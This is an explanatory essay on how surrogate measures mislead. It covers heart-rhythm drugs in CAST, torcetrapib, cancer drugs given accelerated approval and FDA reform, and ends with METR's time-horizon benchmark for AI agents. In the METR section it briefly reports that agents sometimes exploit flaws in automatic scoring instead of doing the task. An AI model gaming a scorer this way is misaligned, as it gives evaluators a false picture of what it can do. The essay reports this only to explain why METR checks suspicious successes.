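The best-known case of the surrogate paradox involves heart-rhythm drugs given after a heart attack. Many people who have had a heart attack get extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death and notes that doctors often treated them with drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, tested whether they also kept people alive. Two of them, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate compared with placebo.

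### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack damages the heart muscle and often the electrical system that times its beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains why the extra beats looked dangerous. Because an extra beat comes early, the left ventricle, which pumps blood around the body, has less time to fill and pumps less blood. Extra beats can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers instead of pumping and the patient soon dies. If extra beats led to sudden death, suppressing them should have prevented some deaths.

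Doctors' experience with their own patients probably strengthened this belief. People whose extra beats are easy to suppress live longer. In data from CAST and its continuation, they were about 40% less likely to die of an arrhythmia (an abnormal heart rhythm) than people whose beats were hard to suppress. Fewer of them had a history of heart failure or earlier heart attacks, though adjusting for such factors shrank the difference only a little. Easy suppression seems to be a sign of a healthier heart, so a doctor who saw these patients do well could easily have credited the drug.

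There was already some reason for doubt, because beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, reduced deaths after heart attacks, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmias. The trial's American government sponsor ran a pilot study of four drugs in 500 patients to see whether suppression was feasible, then went ahead with the full trial. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 4,400 patients at 27 centres.

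The sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes how the researchers chose patients:

1. Patients wore a portable heart monitor for at least 18 hours. They needed an average of six or more extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.
2. Their hearts also had to pump weakly. The limit was an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 55% in the first 90 days after the heart attack and 40% after that.
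3. Eligible patients tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine. To continue, they needed a drug that they could tolerate and that cut their extra beats by at least 80% and runs of consecutive extra beats by at least 90%.
4. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which.

According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had started the drug-testing phase by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and entered the randomised trial. The surrogate had therefore improved in every patient whose survival the trial compared, so a benefit should have appeared in these patients if suppressing extra beats saved lives.

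The trial's safety board looked at the interim results in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, so even the most favourable plausible reading was a 60% increase in deaths. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, which covers slightly more patients, divides the deaths by cause:

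| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Moricizine looked less dangerous at first, so the trial continued with it alone. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early too.

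A much smaller trial of another rhythm drug, lorcainide, shows how easily researchers could miss such a result. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that after six weeks, 8% of the lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 38% on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who received lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective rhythm drug and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

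#### Why the drugs killed

Encainide and flecainide block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain why this is dangerous in muscle that is short of blood (ischaemic muscle). The signal already travels unevenly there, and slowing it further can block it in one place while it continues slowly along a neighbouring path. It may then re-enter tissue that has recovered and set off another beat, and it can keep circling this way until the heart's rhythm breaks down. A drug can therefore remove the small extra beats and still make a fatal arrhythmia more likely.

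Several findings fit this account. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in CAST patients who had had a non-Q-wave infarction, a type of heart attack that tends to leave living muscle short of blood, and by 1.7 in the other patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* reviews experiments on dogs with acute ischaemia, in which flecainide caused dangerous rhythms, usually fibrillation, at about a twentieth of the concentration needed in dogs whose heart attacks had healed. Nonfatal problems such as repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both arms of CAST, which suggests that the drugs made some attacks fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. However, researchers put this explanation together after the deaths, and the trial's investigators wrote in 1991 that the mechanism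 was unknown.

The extra beats may also have been a symptom of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. Among CAST's placebo patients, those with more extra beats did not die at a higher rate. This evidence is weak because all of them had frequent extra beats that a drug could suppress, so the trial had no patients with few extra beats for comparison. But if the extra beats did not cause deaths, suppressing them had no benefit, and patients got only the drugs' other effects.

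### Statins and torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside particles called lipoproteins. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. Drug developers therefore tried to lower LDL and raise HDL.

From the start, the benefit of lowering LDL depended on the treatment. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming reviewed the history in a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Presentation by Thomas Fleming*. In fifty trials, early treatments, including special diets, hormones and older drugs, lowered LDL by about 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not change. Statins, which make the liver produce less cholesterol, lowered LDL by about 30%. They reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths, and the fall in LDL predicted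 the gain in survival.

Torcetrapib looked even more promising because it improved both measures. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Blocking CETP had prevented clogged arteries in rabbits, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, and early human studies found large rises in HDL.

Pfizer tested its drug torcetrapib in a trial called ILLUMINATE, with 15,067 patients aged 45 to 75. NEJM Clinician reports that 82% had cardiovascular disease and the other 18% had diabetes. All took the statin atorvastatin and had already brought their LDL below 100 milligrams per decilitre. Half also took 60 milligrams of torcetrapib a day and half took a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The main outcome was the time to a first major cardiovascular event, defined as death from coronary heart disease, a nonfatal heart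 attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for unstable chest pain. The researchers planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but they stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median of 550 days.

| Measure | Result with torcetrapib |
|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol after one year | up 72.1% |
| LDL cholesterol after one year | down 24.9% |
| Systolic blood pressure after one year | up 5.4 mm Hg |
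| Rate of major cardiovascular events, relative to placebo | 1.25 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.44) |
| Rate of death from any cause, relative to placebo | 1.58 (95% interval 1.14 to 2.19) |

The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often, even though the rise in blood pressure was the obvious suspect for the harm. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and patients with larger falls in potassium had a higher risk of death. This suggests that aldosterone may have contributed to the deaths, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after seeing the results. The cause is still uncertain. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* recently identified 17 blood proteins through which the drug may have caused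 harm.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* questions whether side effects alone explain torcetrapib's failure. If the theory behind the drug had been right, the better cholesterol readings should have prevented many deaths, and side effects would have had to outweigh that benefit to cause net harm. The paper's arithmetic is shaky because it assumes that a 75% rise in HDL should cut deaths by 75%. Its comparison with dalcetrapib is more convincing. That drug also blocks CETP and did not raise blood pressure, yet it did not reduce cardiovascular deaths either. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* notes that evacetrapib, another drug of this class, was also ineffective but harmless. Most likely, raising HDL in this way did little for patients, and torcetrapib was also toxic.

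*Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes a two-year trial of torcetrapib in 900 people with inherited high cholesterol. The drug raised HDL by 52% and lowered LDL by 21%, but scans showed that it did not slow the thickening of the neck artery walls. In one artery, the thickening may have been worse.

### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

Fleming and his fellow biostatistician David DeMets sorted such failures into four mechanisms in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). The table uses their letters for these mechanisms.

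| Mechanism | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. The surrogate is not on the causal path from disease to outcome | Improving it does nothing | Raising immune-cell counts to stop mothers passing on HIV |
| B. The disease causes harm by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one through the surrogate | The surrogate exaggerates the benefit | Clearing resistant bacteria from the gut but not the skin |
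| C. The treatment works by a path that the surrogate misses | A useful treatment looks useless | Gamma-interferon for an inherited immune disorder |
| D. The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease process | The surrogate misses harm, or extra benefit | Encainide, flecainide and torcetrapib |

Fleming gave most of these examples in his talk. Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus attacks, are much less likely to infect their babies. But raising the count with a drug does not affect transmission, because the cells do not carry the virus to the child. The bacterial example is a proposal to judge antibiotics by whether they clear resistant bacteria from the gut, but bacteria on the skin could still get into the blood.

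Relying on a surrogate can also lead doctors to reject a treatment that works. Doctors hoped gamma-interferon would help children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells cannot kill bacteria properly. They considered measuring only how well those cells killed bacteria, because they were reluctant to give half the children three placebo injections a week. In the end they ran a trial that counted serious infections. Gamma-interferon cut these by 70% but had no effect on the measure of bacterial killing.

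Fleming puts CAST under D, and the early cholesterol treatments fit there too, since deaths from other causes rose as coronary deaths fell. Torcetrapib is harder to classify. Other CETP drugs failed to help patients, which suggests that raising HDL is an instance of A. But A can explain only why a drug doesn't help, not why torcetrapib killed people, so D has to account for the trial's result. The same reasoning applies to CAST if the extra beats were only a symptom.

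D is also the hardest mechanism to rule out in advance, because however well researchers understand a disease and its surrogate, they can miss an effect that comes from the drug alone. Such effects violate Prentice's fourth condition, but Fleming pointed out that a drug's hidden benefits and harms can cancel out, so that its effect on patients exactly matches what the surrogate predicts. The surrogate could still mislead researchers about the next drug, which may have only hidden harms.

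### Validity for one kind of treatment

After the statin trials, a researcher could reasonably have called LDL a validated surrogate. Fleming uses "bridging" to mean applying a surrogate that worked for one treatment to another with a different mode of action, as people did in going from statins to torcetrapib. He would prefer to validate each surrogate separately for each class of drugs. Evidence from many different classes helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will work for a new class. In his talk at the National Academies, he said that such evidence had seemed to support cholesterol as a surrogate until torcetrapib.

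DeMets warns in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* that success for one drug does not guarantee success for the next, even in the same class. For example, torcetrapib and evacetrapib both block CETP, but only torcetrapib caused harm.

He also describes a real drug similar to the brittle-bone drug in the previous section's example. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone growth, and researchers tested it in 202 women with osteoporosis. It raised spinal bone density by 35%, but the women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures and 72 other fractures, compared with 136 and 24 in the placebo group. The added bone was evidently weaker than expected for its density.

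A marker can also mislead when the same drug is given at a higher dose. Epoetin, which increases the number of red blood cells, partly corrects the anaemia of people with kidney failure. Researchers tested whether raising patients' red-cell levels to normal with a higher dose would save lives. Within each arm of the trial, patients whose red-cell level was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised the level by nearly 10 points, so Fleming calculated that deaths should have fallen by at least 25%. Deaths instead rose by 30%, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots.

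Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have wrongly applied the CAST result to people with quite different heart conditions. Nearly 80% of the patients in CAST had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. In a study of 348 patients who took flecainide for at least a year, ten-year survival was similar whether or not they had narrowed coronary arteries. But these patients had already tolerated the drug for a year, and the study did not randomise them. In a larger comparison, patients with badly narrowed arteries did worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on sotalol, a different kind of rhythm drug. Flecainide may be safe for some people with heart disease, but only a randomised trial could show which ones.

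A claim that a surrogate is valid must therefore specify the treatment, dose, patients and outcome. In AI research, a benchmark's record with one way of improving models, such as adding compute, may be weak evidence of how well it works with another, such as letting agents choose the experiments.

### Viral load in HIV treatment

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, proved to be a reliable surrogate. The biological case for it was strong, because HIV causes AIDS by multiplying and destroying the immune system, and the drugs stop it from multiplying. Randomised trials in the 1990s followed patients until they developed AIDS or died, and found that drug combinations that suppressed the virus more also prevented more illness and death.

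The CD4 count had also seemed a natural choice of marker, but it performed worse. DeMets describes a trial that compared two early HIV drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months, CD4 counts were 20 cells higher on ddI than on ddC, yet 100 patients on ddI died, compared with 88 on ddC. The difference in deaths could be chance, but the drug with the higher CD4 counts did not save more lives in this trial.

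Even viral load is more reliable for some patients than for others. Fleming judged it "pretty reliable" when a drug keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150, whose immune systems are already badly damaged. He thought it was much harder to say whether lowering the virus early would improve the long-term prospects of people with new infections, who face many more years in which side effects or drug resistance could change the result. Researchers would also have the shortest wait for the true outcome in patients close to AIDS. Fleming concluded that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least," having noticed the same pattern in colon cancer.

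### When waiting costs lives

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, acknowledges that surrogates save time and money and let researchers run trials with fewer patients. *Are Surrogate Markers Adequate to Assess Cardiovascular Disease Drugs?* (1999) adds that surrogates can bring much faster approval, and that they have both succeeded and failed in the past. For people with advanced HIV in the early 1990s, speed mattered more than anything else because many would have died before a long trial ended, and a drug had to be very harmful to be worse than no treatment.

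In CAST, by contrast, only 26 of the 743 patients on placebo died. If the drugs had prevented a fifth of such deaths, they would have saved about 5 people in a group that size. Instead, they killed about 37. Weighing 5 lives saved against 37 lost, giving the drugs before the trial made sense only if the chance of such harm was below about 12%, or 5 in 42. Doctors may well have thought it was. They had a plausible mechanism, a strong association and patients who seemed to do well, but no evidence from any treatment that suppressing extra beats made people live longer.

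The drugs' harm also became clear before these trials were due to end, after an average of ten months for encainide and flecainide in CAST and about a year and a half for torcetrapib in ILLUMINATE. Benefits can take longer to appear, and early signs can mislead. In a trial of 1,441 people with diabetes that DeMets describes, tight control of blood sugar at first seemed to worsen the tiny bulges in the eye's blood vessels that doctors used as a surrogate for blindness. After an average of six years, the same treatment had clearly reduced loss of sight.

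## Cancer drugs approved on tumour measurements

In 1992, during the HIV epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, a compromise between waiting for the true outcome and trusting a surrogate outright. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial doesn't or if the company delays the trial.

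"Reasonably likely" is a lower bar than validation. The Institute for Progress gives blood pressure as an example of a validated surrogate for strokes. A reasonably likely surrogate may have only a good biological argument and some clinical evidence behind it. Cancer drugs now receive 85% of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune (2024). Each approval covers one indication (a particular use of the drug), so a drug can lose one and stay on the market for others.

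### Response, progression and survival

Most cancer trials report some or all of these measures:

- Response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%.
- Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or spreads, or the patient dies, whichever comes first.
- Overall survival is the time until the patient dies of any cause.

Tumours seldom shrink on their own, so a company can measure a drug's response rate without a control group. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) found that, among trials supporting American cancer drug approvals, those without a control group had a median of 101 patients, while the randomised trials had a median of 282 in the treatment arm alone.

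Trials that measure progression-free survival need a control group, because some cancers grow slowly even without treatment. They still give results sooner than trials that measure overall survival, since the cancer usually progresses well before the patient dies. But progression is more open to interpretation than death, because doctors judge it mostly from scans, and two doctors can read the same scan differently.

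### Bevacizumab for breast cancer

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA had already approved it for colorectal cancer when Genentech applied to sell it for breast cancer that had spread. The main evidence was E2100, a randomised trial that compared Avastin plus the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with paclitaxel alone. The FDA's head of cancer drugs gives the results in a memo, Pazdur (2010), *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*.

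Adding Avastin to paclitaxel extended median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. The hazard ratio was 0.48, meaning that at any given time women on Avastin were progressing or dying at about half the rate of women on paclitaxel alone. Tumours responded in 48.9% of women on Avastin and 22.2% of the others. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.05, so the trial did not establish that Avastin helped women live longer.

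The FDA's outside advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007. They saw flaws in how the investigators had run the trial, and they doubted that slower progression mattered much to a woman who did not live longer or feel better. The FDA approved the drug anyway in February 2008, because it was impressed by the size of the effect and thought the survival figures made serious harm unlikely. Genentech already had two more trials under way, AVADO and RIBBON1. To keep the approval, it had to show either a gain in progression-free survival similar to E2100's or a gain in overall survival.

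| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months |

Every gain in the table is statistically significant, but none of the trials found a significant gain in overall survival. The later trials found smaller gains than E2100, though how much smaller depends on the measure. E2100 found a 52% reduction in the rate of progression or death, compared with 31% to 38% in the later trials. The gain in the median was roughly half as large as in E2100 in one later comparison and about a fifth as large in the other two.

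E2100's result may have been partly luck. Its investigators stopped it early, after 357 of the 546 planned events, because Avastin seemed to be working. Stopping a trial when its results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit, whereas AVADO and RIBBON1 ran almost to the end. Avastin's supporters suggested instead that it works unusually well with paclitaxel, but Pazdur found no clinical or laboratory evidence for this.

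The harms were clearer. Avastin caused high blood pressure, bleeding, blood clots and perforations, and according to the FDA it killed 0.8% to 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials. Many women and their families wrote to the FDA to say that the drug had helped. Pazdur accepted that it may have helped some, but these women were also on chemotherapy, so nobody could tell which drug had helped, and nobody could predict who would benefit from Avastin.

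The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010. Genentech contested the decision and obtained a two-day hearing in June 2011, at which the panel again backed withdrawal, by 6 to 0, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the breast cancer approval that November, 16 months after the first vote. Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* puts the drug's cost at about $88,000 a year and notes that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, planned to keep paying for it.

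This was a milder failure than that of the heart-rhythm drugs, since no trial showed that Avastin shortened women's lives overall. The FDA's condition also had a weakness. If AVADO and RIBBON1 had matched the 5.5 months, Genentech would have kept the indication without evidence that women lived longer or felt better.

### How often longer survival followed

Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad carried out one of the first audits of such approvals in 2015. They examined all 54 cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012 and searched the literature for later survival results. According to The ASCO Post, 36 relied on a surrogate, 19 on response rate and 17 on progression-free or disease-free survival. Elbaz and colleagues later did the same for 392 approvals between 2006 and January 2023. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers only accelerated approvals,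 from 2012 to 2020.

| Audit | Approvals | Longer survival shown | Tested, but not shown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Prasad | 36 based on surrogates | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Elbaz and colleagues | 277 based on surrogates and not withdrawn | 38 | 109 | 130 |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 accelerated, including withdrawn | 27 | 30 | 33 |

Of the drugs with a known result, 22%, 26% and 47% extended survival. The last figure may be higher because it covers years in which very effective immunotherapies arrived. All three figures probably understate how many drugs work. Patients in a control group often switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the survival gap between the groups, and a small trial can miss a real gain. A drug can also improve patients' lives without extending them, although Elbaz and colleagues cite research that finds this uncommon.

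*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, and counted better quality of life as well as longer survival as a benefit. After more than five years, trials had shown a benefit for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine received it without evidence that patients lived longer or better. Another ten had been withdrawn, and trials for the remaining seven were still running.

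The gap arises because the FDA often lets companies confirm one surrogate with another. Of 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined in a wider sample, 19 relied on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival and 7 on response rate. The FDA granted the remaining conversion despite a negative confirmatory trial. A second tumour measurement can show that the first result wasn't due to chance, but not whether the drug damages the heart.

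Such confirmation matters because drugs' effects on tumour measurements have not been shown to reliably predict their effects on survival. Prasad, Kim and Burotto (2015) reviewed the published studies of this association across trials and found that most reported low correlations. All of these studies used only some of the available trials, so even the high correlations are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival.

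The association also varies by cancer. Progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer and poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. Drug developers use the table as a guide, although it does not indicate how strong the evidence is for each surrogate.

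### The case for early access

Measuring tumours instead of survival shortens trials. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) compared trials behind 188 indications and estimated that replacing overall survival with progression-free survival shortens a study by about 11 months, and replacing it with response rate by about 19 months. Patients with advanced cancer may not live that long. Shorter trials also attract investment. The Institute for Progress cites research in which blood cancers, where surrogates supported 92% of approvals, drew more than twice as much private research investment as solid tumours, where surrogates supported 53%.

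Validating every surrogate before using it would be much slower. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013. Researchers had decades of trial data, which they would not have for a new marker.

Some early approvals have done a great deal of good. Imatinib transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia, and Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave Medicare patients 76,164 additional years of life between 2012 and 2022. That averages about five months for each of the 178,708 patients, but three of the 90 drug uses, one in melanoma and two in lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. The estimated gain was zero for 41 uses and negative for four. The extra treatment cost Medicare $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained overall and $4.5 million per year of life gained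 in breast cancer.

The model may underestimate some drugs because it counts those without survival data as having no benefit. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results from ordinary care, where most of the new drugs were associated with better outcomes than existing treatments. However, most of the team works at the drug company Genentech, and because patients were not randomised, healthier ones may have been more likely to get the new drugs.

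FDA staff defended the system in a 25-year review. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports that they found confirmed clinical benefit for more than half of the cancer approvals. This is compatible with the bleaker audits, because the FDA accepts evidence of benefit that the auditors do not. The main question is whether slowing a tumour is worth something to a patient in itself. Many of these drugs are modest successes if it is, but expensive disappointments if patients value it only because they expect to live longer or feel better.

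### The 2022 reform

Congress intervened because confirmatory trials were starting late. More than a year after approval, some companies had not settled a trial's design or enrolled any patients, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is "Underway"*. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 lets the FDA set conditions on these trials and require that a trial be underway before approval or soon afterwards. It also gives the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

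The FDA published draft guidance on accelerated approval in December 2024, and on when a confirmatory trial counts as "underway" in January 2025. Under the second draft, a trial generally counts once it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and seems likely to meet it. Clinical Leader (2026) noted in May that the agency had still not published final guidance but was already applying the framework. Withdrawals have continued. According to IntuitionLabs, Tazverik lost its indications for a sarcoma and a lymphoma in June 2026 after a confirmatory trial raised a safety concern.

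The reform does not cover most approvals that rely on surrogates. In Elbaz and colleagues' data, the FDA approved 305 indications on a surrogate, and only 115 were accelerated approvals. The other 190 were regular approvals, which did not require the company to run a confirmatory trial. A *JAMA* study from July 2026, covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, found the same pattern over two decades. Making accelerated approval stricter could make regular approval on a surrogate more attractive to companies.

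### Conditions for provisional reliance

Relying provisionally on a surrogate works only if the regulator decides in advance which outcome will determine whether the drug stays approved. For example, the FDA approved the myeloma drug Pepaxto on response rate. In the confirmatory trial, Pepaxto delayed progression by about two months compared with another drug, but patients who took it survived for a median of 19.8 months, against 25.0 for those on the other drug. The difference in survival could be due to chance, but a company that had to confirm only progression-free survival could have presented the trial as a success. The FDA withdrew its approval of Pepaxto in February 2024, in the first use of the new procedure.

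The regulator also needs a deadline, because delay keeps drugs that don't work on the market. Tibau Martorell and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found that the most beneficial drugs tend to complete their confirmatory trials soonest. Of the six breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, the three that extended survival spent an average of 16.3 months under accelerated approval, while the other three spent 36.4. Most of the women with early access therefore took drugs that did not help them live longer. Medicare's cost per year of life would have fallen by about a third if early access to every drug had ended after 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial.

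Finally, someone must have both the power and a reason to reverse the decision. Edward Cliff, who worked on the 2024 audit with Liu, warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then becomes harder to make companies finish trials or to remove drugs. Insurers can provide some of that leverage. Medicare kept paying for Avastin in breast cancer, but after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 for clearing a protein from the brain, Medicare would pay for it only in trials that measured whether patients got better.

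An AI company that uses a benchmark as a proxy for safe behaviour could accept the same terms. It would name the behaviour it will check, set a date for the check, and agree beforehand to stop using the model if the model fails.

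## Task length and research benchmarks

METR's time horizon is the best-known indicator of progress in AI agents. It rates a model by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the model can complete. Forecasters use it to estimate when AI could take over research projects that last weeks or months. METR relies on such trends in its own risk assessments. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the improvement in capabilities to judge what might become dangerous over the next six months.

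### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from jobs of a few seconds to projects of many hours, and each comes with clear instructions and an automatic way of scoring the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. Some tasks have no reliable human time, and METR then uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
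2. An agent attempts each task six times. METR checks suspicious successes, because agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. Length enters as a logarithm, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

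Write *t* for the human time a task takes, *h* for the 50% horizon and *β* for the slope of the curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>)

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If its 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes, then *β* log₂(720/70) = ln 4, because an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. This gives a *β* of about 0.41, so each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. For a 4-hour task, *β* log₂(12/4) is about 0.65, and the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.65</sup>), or 66%.

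| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The curve is shallow, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. At 99% reliability, the same formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

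A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, although people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

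### From 50 minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), using 170 tasks. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have grown faster in 2024. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3.

| Model | Estimate added | 50% time horizon |
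|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Spring 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

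The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks changed. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks, and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. Most of the 14 models it remeasured stayed within their earlier confidence intervals, but the doubling time for the trend since 2023 changed to 4.3 months.

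METR acknowledged in its February progress report that even the larger suite, version 1.1, was already nearly saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve almost all of its tasks, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. METR needs tasks that a model usually fails, as well as tasks it usually solves, to find where the model's curve crosses 50%.

With few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis affect the results more. METR found an error in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting the error in March cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less.

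The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to almost 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.3 months. For Mythos Preview, METR gave a lower bound with a wide interval and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure may have been much higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that the model completed two of three AI research tasks in Anthropic's own tests that would take an expert more than 40 hours. It infers that the model's horizon probably exceeded 40 hours, although three tasks are limited evidence.

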